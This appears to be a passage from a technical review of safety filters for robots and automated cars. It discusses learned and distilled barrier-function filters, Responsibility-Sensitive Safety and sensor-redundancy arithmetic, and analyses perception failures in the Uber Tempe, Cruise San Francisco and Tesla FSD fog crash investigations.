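With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, and the share of episodes that ended in contact with a wall or the block fell from 48% to 7%. The unchanged world model had discarded information about the block, even though the block was visible in the images. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter based on this model made the same decision for both scenes every time. Despite this failure, it met the 2% target overall because most hazards involved walls.

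The refusals depend on what each encoder discards, but evidently also on how easily a small classifier can learn from the representation. The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full true state, more than it refused with the separate encoder. The comparison covers only one environment, with a single training run for each of the first two designs.

The conformal guarantee, which concerns actual contacts in the simulator, limits the chance of accepting a hazard to 2%, and braking after a refusal provably keeps the ball safe. But the hazards used for calibration came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave actions chosen deliberately by a planner to future work.

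### Copying a filter that knows the true state

Designers can write down a barrier function for collisions, but a robot with only a colour camera has difficulty computing it. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* avoids this computation by training a network to copy the filter's output. In a photorealistic simulation of the environment where the robot will operate, a teacher filter solves the usual quadratic program using the obstacles' true positions. The student network receives three recent colour images, the robot's speed and the proposed command, and learns to return the teacher's corrected command.

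*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions* lets the teacher consider a person only if that person appears in one of the three images, because the student cannot learn to react to something it cannot see. The teacher also estimates the person's velocity from the moments those images capture and adds a margin for the uncertainty. Without the margin, the share of runs in which the student's robot hit a person rose from 10.8% to 15.3%.

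In simulation, the robot avoided collisions in 53.0% of runs without a filter, 91.5% with the teacher and 86.1% with the student, averaged over three places and three navigation policies. In the real versions of the same places, it avoided collisions in 39 of 90 runs without the filter and 71 of 90 with it. The student had trained separately for each place, so these results do not show how it would perform in a new building.

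The student copies the teacher's commands but does not calculate h or check that its own commands satisfy the barrier condition. The teacher's proof therefore does not cover the student, and the only evidence of the student's safety comes from test runs. If the student overlooks a person, it may return the proposed command unchanged. The teacher's guarantee is also limited, because it does not cover people outside the recent images and its velocity margin is not a probabilistic bound.

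## What road accidents and investigations show

Outside the laboratory, perception failures are best documented in automated cars, because investigators have reconstructed several crashes from the cars' logs. None of these cars ran a proven filter of the kind described so far. They had simpler safety components: a rule for emergency braking, a rule for stopping after a collision, and a warning for poor visibility. In each case, wrong or missing information from perception contributed to the component's failure. The crashes therefore show which perception errors occur in traffic and how safety rules respond to them.

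### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The car industry has also produced a formal safety model meant for mass deployment, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS turns everyday rules of careful driving into formulas and is meant to guarantee that the car will never cause a collision. The car could still be in one, since a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it.

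The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The smallest safe gap between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

where ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the braking it then guarantees, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 m.

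If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at b or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. The definition of d_min ensures that it stops in time. Repeating the argument for every dangerous moment proves that the rear car never hits the front car, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. The car works out a separate limit for each neighbour and obeys the strictest, as in a barrier filter with several obstacles.

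The proof depends heavily on B. If B were unlimited, the car would have to assume that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly and keep 54 m away, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that such models should make explicit, but does not set their values.

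RSS is more permissive about hidden road users than the worst-case proofs. It lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step out. It also lets a car follow another so closely that it could not stop for a stationary vehicle revealed when the car in front swerves. At 30 m/s, with braking of 10 m/s², stopping takes 45 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that motorway drivers commonly leave much smaller gaps. These assumptions keep traffic moving, but they mean a car can be in a collision without having broken any rule.

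*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS describes its rules through equations of motion without formalising them logically, so nobody can derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this with a machine-checked proof that the rules for following another car prevent collisions. Neither the objection nor the proof deals with errors in the inputs. If perception reports a stationary car as moving at 20 m/s, the formula in the example gives a safe distance of 29 m when the car needs 54 m, and if perception misses the car entirely, the formula is not applied to it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, lists a later extension called PURSS that aims to make the rules account for perceptual uncertainty.

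### Do two sensor systems multiply reliability?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately from the driving rules. They distinguish missed objects, "ghost" objects, wrong measurements and wrong meanings, such as a misread traffic light colour. For ride comfort, they judge an error by its effect on the planner, much as in a perception contract. The action chosen from the estimated state must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be almost as good as the one chosen from the true state.

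They would measure this on recordings of human drivers, arguing that any reasonable driving policy changes the distribution of scenes only slightly. In the conformal experiments with chairs, a new route exposed the robot to views where its perception errors were larger, which gives reason to doubt that argument.

The model relies on redundancy for safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours and want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours by driving would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough if at least two independent subsystems can detect each object.

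Independence could greatly reduce the testing needed. If two subsystems each fail once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. About 95,000 hours of testing without a failure would establish the one-in-32,000 rate for each subsystem at 95% confidence.

This argument can fail in fog even if neither subsystem affects the other. Suppose 1% of driving hours are foggy, and each subsystem fails in 0.3% of foggy hours and never in clear weather. Each then fails about once in 33,000 hours overall, which looks sufficient. But the chance that both fail in the same hour is 0.01 × 0.003², or 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is 90 times the target. If a shared cause that disables both at once accounts for 1% of each subsystem's failures, the joint rate is about 300 times the target.

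Engineers can repair the argument for fog by testing in fog. In this example, each subsystem would have to complete about 9,500 foggy hours without a failure, and the failures would have to be independent within fog. Engineers can also combine sensors with different weaknesses, since fog affects radar much less than cameras and lidar. The remaining problem is a shared cause of failure that nobody has thought to test. To rule that out by driving alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a joint failure, and redundancy was supposed to make such long tests unnecessary.

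### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software recorded.

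| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
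| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's tracking history, including the evidence that the object was moving. While a classification lasted, the software assumed behaviour typical of that class, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

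The sensors had a clear view of her and the software detected her, but it estimated her motion wrongly, and a filter needs her motion as much as her position. An RSS-style rule given the same output would have treated her as an object standing still or driving along the next lane, at a safe distance to the side, and would not have triggered braking. The controller in the simulated tests with vanishing vehicles lost its hazard estimate in much the same way.

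The car had radar, lidar and eleven cameras, but a single perception process combined their data. Radar detected her first and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine. Because the shared software could discard what one sensor had found, the extra sensors did not act as independent subsystems.

Design decisions made the perception error more dangerous. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. Even then, it did not brake hard, because its designers allowed that only if it could prevent the collision within set limits. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Instant full braking would have stopped it in about 21 m at the deceleration the police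 found possible on that road. Brakes take time to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly than the recorded 39 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision.

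### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the logs, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the findings in a regulatory filing.

Perception worked well at first. The taxi detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, classified her correctly and tracked her until shortly after the Nissan struck her. The planning software compared her predicted path and the Nissan's with the taxi's, but did not consider that she and the Nissan might collide. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment when a command to brake could have prevented the second impact. The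 taxi began to brake half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's software chose how to stop after a collision based on its estimate of where the impact had occurred. Its track of the woman no longer matched her position, so it registered a frontal collision as a side collision and began to pull over in the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. The taxi reached 7.7 mph and stopped only when the software detected a mismatch between its wheel speeds and treated it as a vehicle fault.

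The main perception fault was a geometric error in the object's track, made worse by a second geometric error, in the map. Occlusion also contributed, because most of the woman's body was outside the lidar's view (Carrier Management, 2024). Her lower legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them, which amounts to a missed object. Unstable classification, a major factor in Tempe, did not contribute to the dragging, because Cruise's collision rule treated all non-vehicles like pedestrians.

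The policy wrongly let the taxi move after a collision without establishing where the person was. A fallback manoeuvre that had been proven safe would not necessarily have helped, because designers usually prove such manoeuvres safe only from states the vehicle can reach in normal operation, and those states do not include a person under the car. Exponent said that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and not moved the car.

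Exponent did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. The filing's main report, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers how Cruise informed regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions.

### Teslas in fog and glare

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility since October 2024. FSD is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, and it perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

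The preliminary phase ended on 18 March 2026 with nine recorded crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

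These are missed objects, but fog also creates a hidden region beyond the camera's range. If the camera can see only 40 m, the car should slow down as it would before a blind corner. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 m/s², it could drive at just under 18 m/s (about 40 mph) and still stop for a stationary vehicle. This requires a reliable estimate of how far the camera can see, which Tesla's visibility check evidently did not provide.

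The check and the detector also depend on the same cameras, so fog or glare can impair both. The driver is the last safeguard, but the same conditions may blind the driver too, and a late warning leaves little time to react. The system's design is therefore at fault as well as its perception.

Tesla began work on an improved visibility check in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also said that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the effect of glare, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the update or in which cars.

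The investigation is now an engineering analysis of an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request for information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the request demanded an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not establish that radar would have prevented these crashes. In August, NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of its answers, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

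### Cases without an established cause

In other recent investigations, it is less clear whether perception was at fault. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which concerns possible traffic violations by cars using FSD, NHTSA asks whether the system can detect signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them properly. A car that runs a red light may have missed the light, misread its colour, or seen it correctly and made a bad decision. The first two are perception errors, and investigators need the car's logs to distinguish them from the third.

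Cars can also brake unnecessarily, and a phantom object is one possible cause. In July 2026, the regulator closed a four-year investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). False alarms may still cause harm, and Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was a precaution against them.

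### Why the cases give no accident rate

Investigators start from crashes, so they do not count the times when the same error did no harm. Nine crashes among 3.2 million Teslas are weak evidence of the risk in fog, because nobody has published how many hours those cars drove in fog with FSD switched on.

The number of crashes is uncertain as well. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. According to a letter released by Senator Markey's office, a car may send Tesla no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy its communication system, so the worst crashes could be the most likely to go uncounted.

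A single event gives only a rough estimate of an injury rate, even when the distance driven is known. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. At 95% confidence, one injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 0.9 million miles and one in about 200 million.

The cases also can't be compared with a car that has a proven filter, because no such car drove the same roads under the same conditions. Engineers could feed the logged perception data into a filter and see when it would have intervened. In Tempe, the result would depend on how the filter handled an object of unknown class. If it used the prediction that the object was stationary, it would have let the car continue. If it treated any object as something that might move into the lane, it could have slowed the car several seconds earlier.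 A replay could not show how often the more cautious filter would have braked for harmless objects on the rest of the route.
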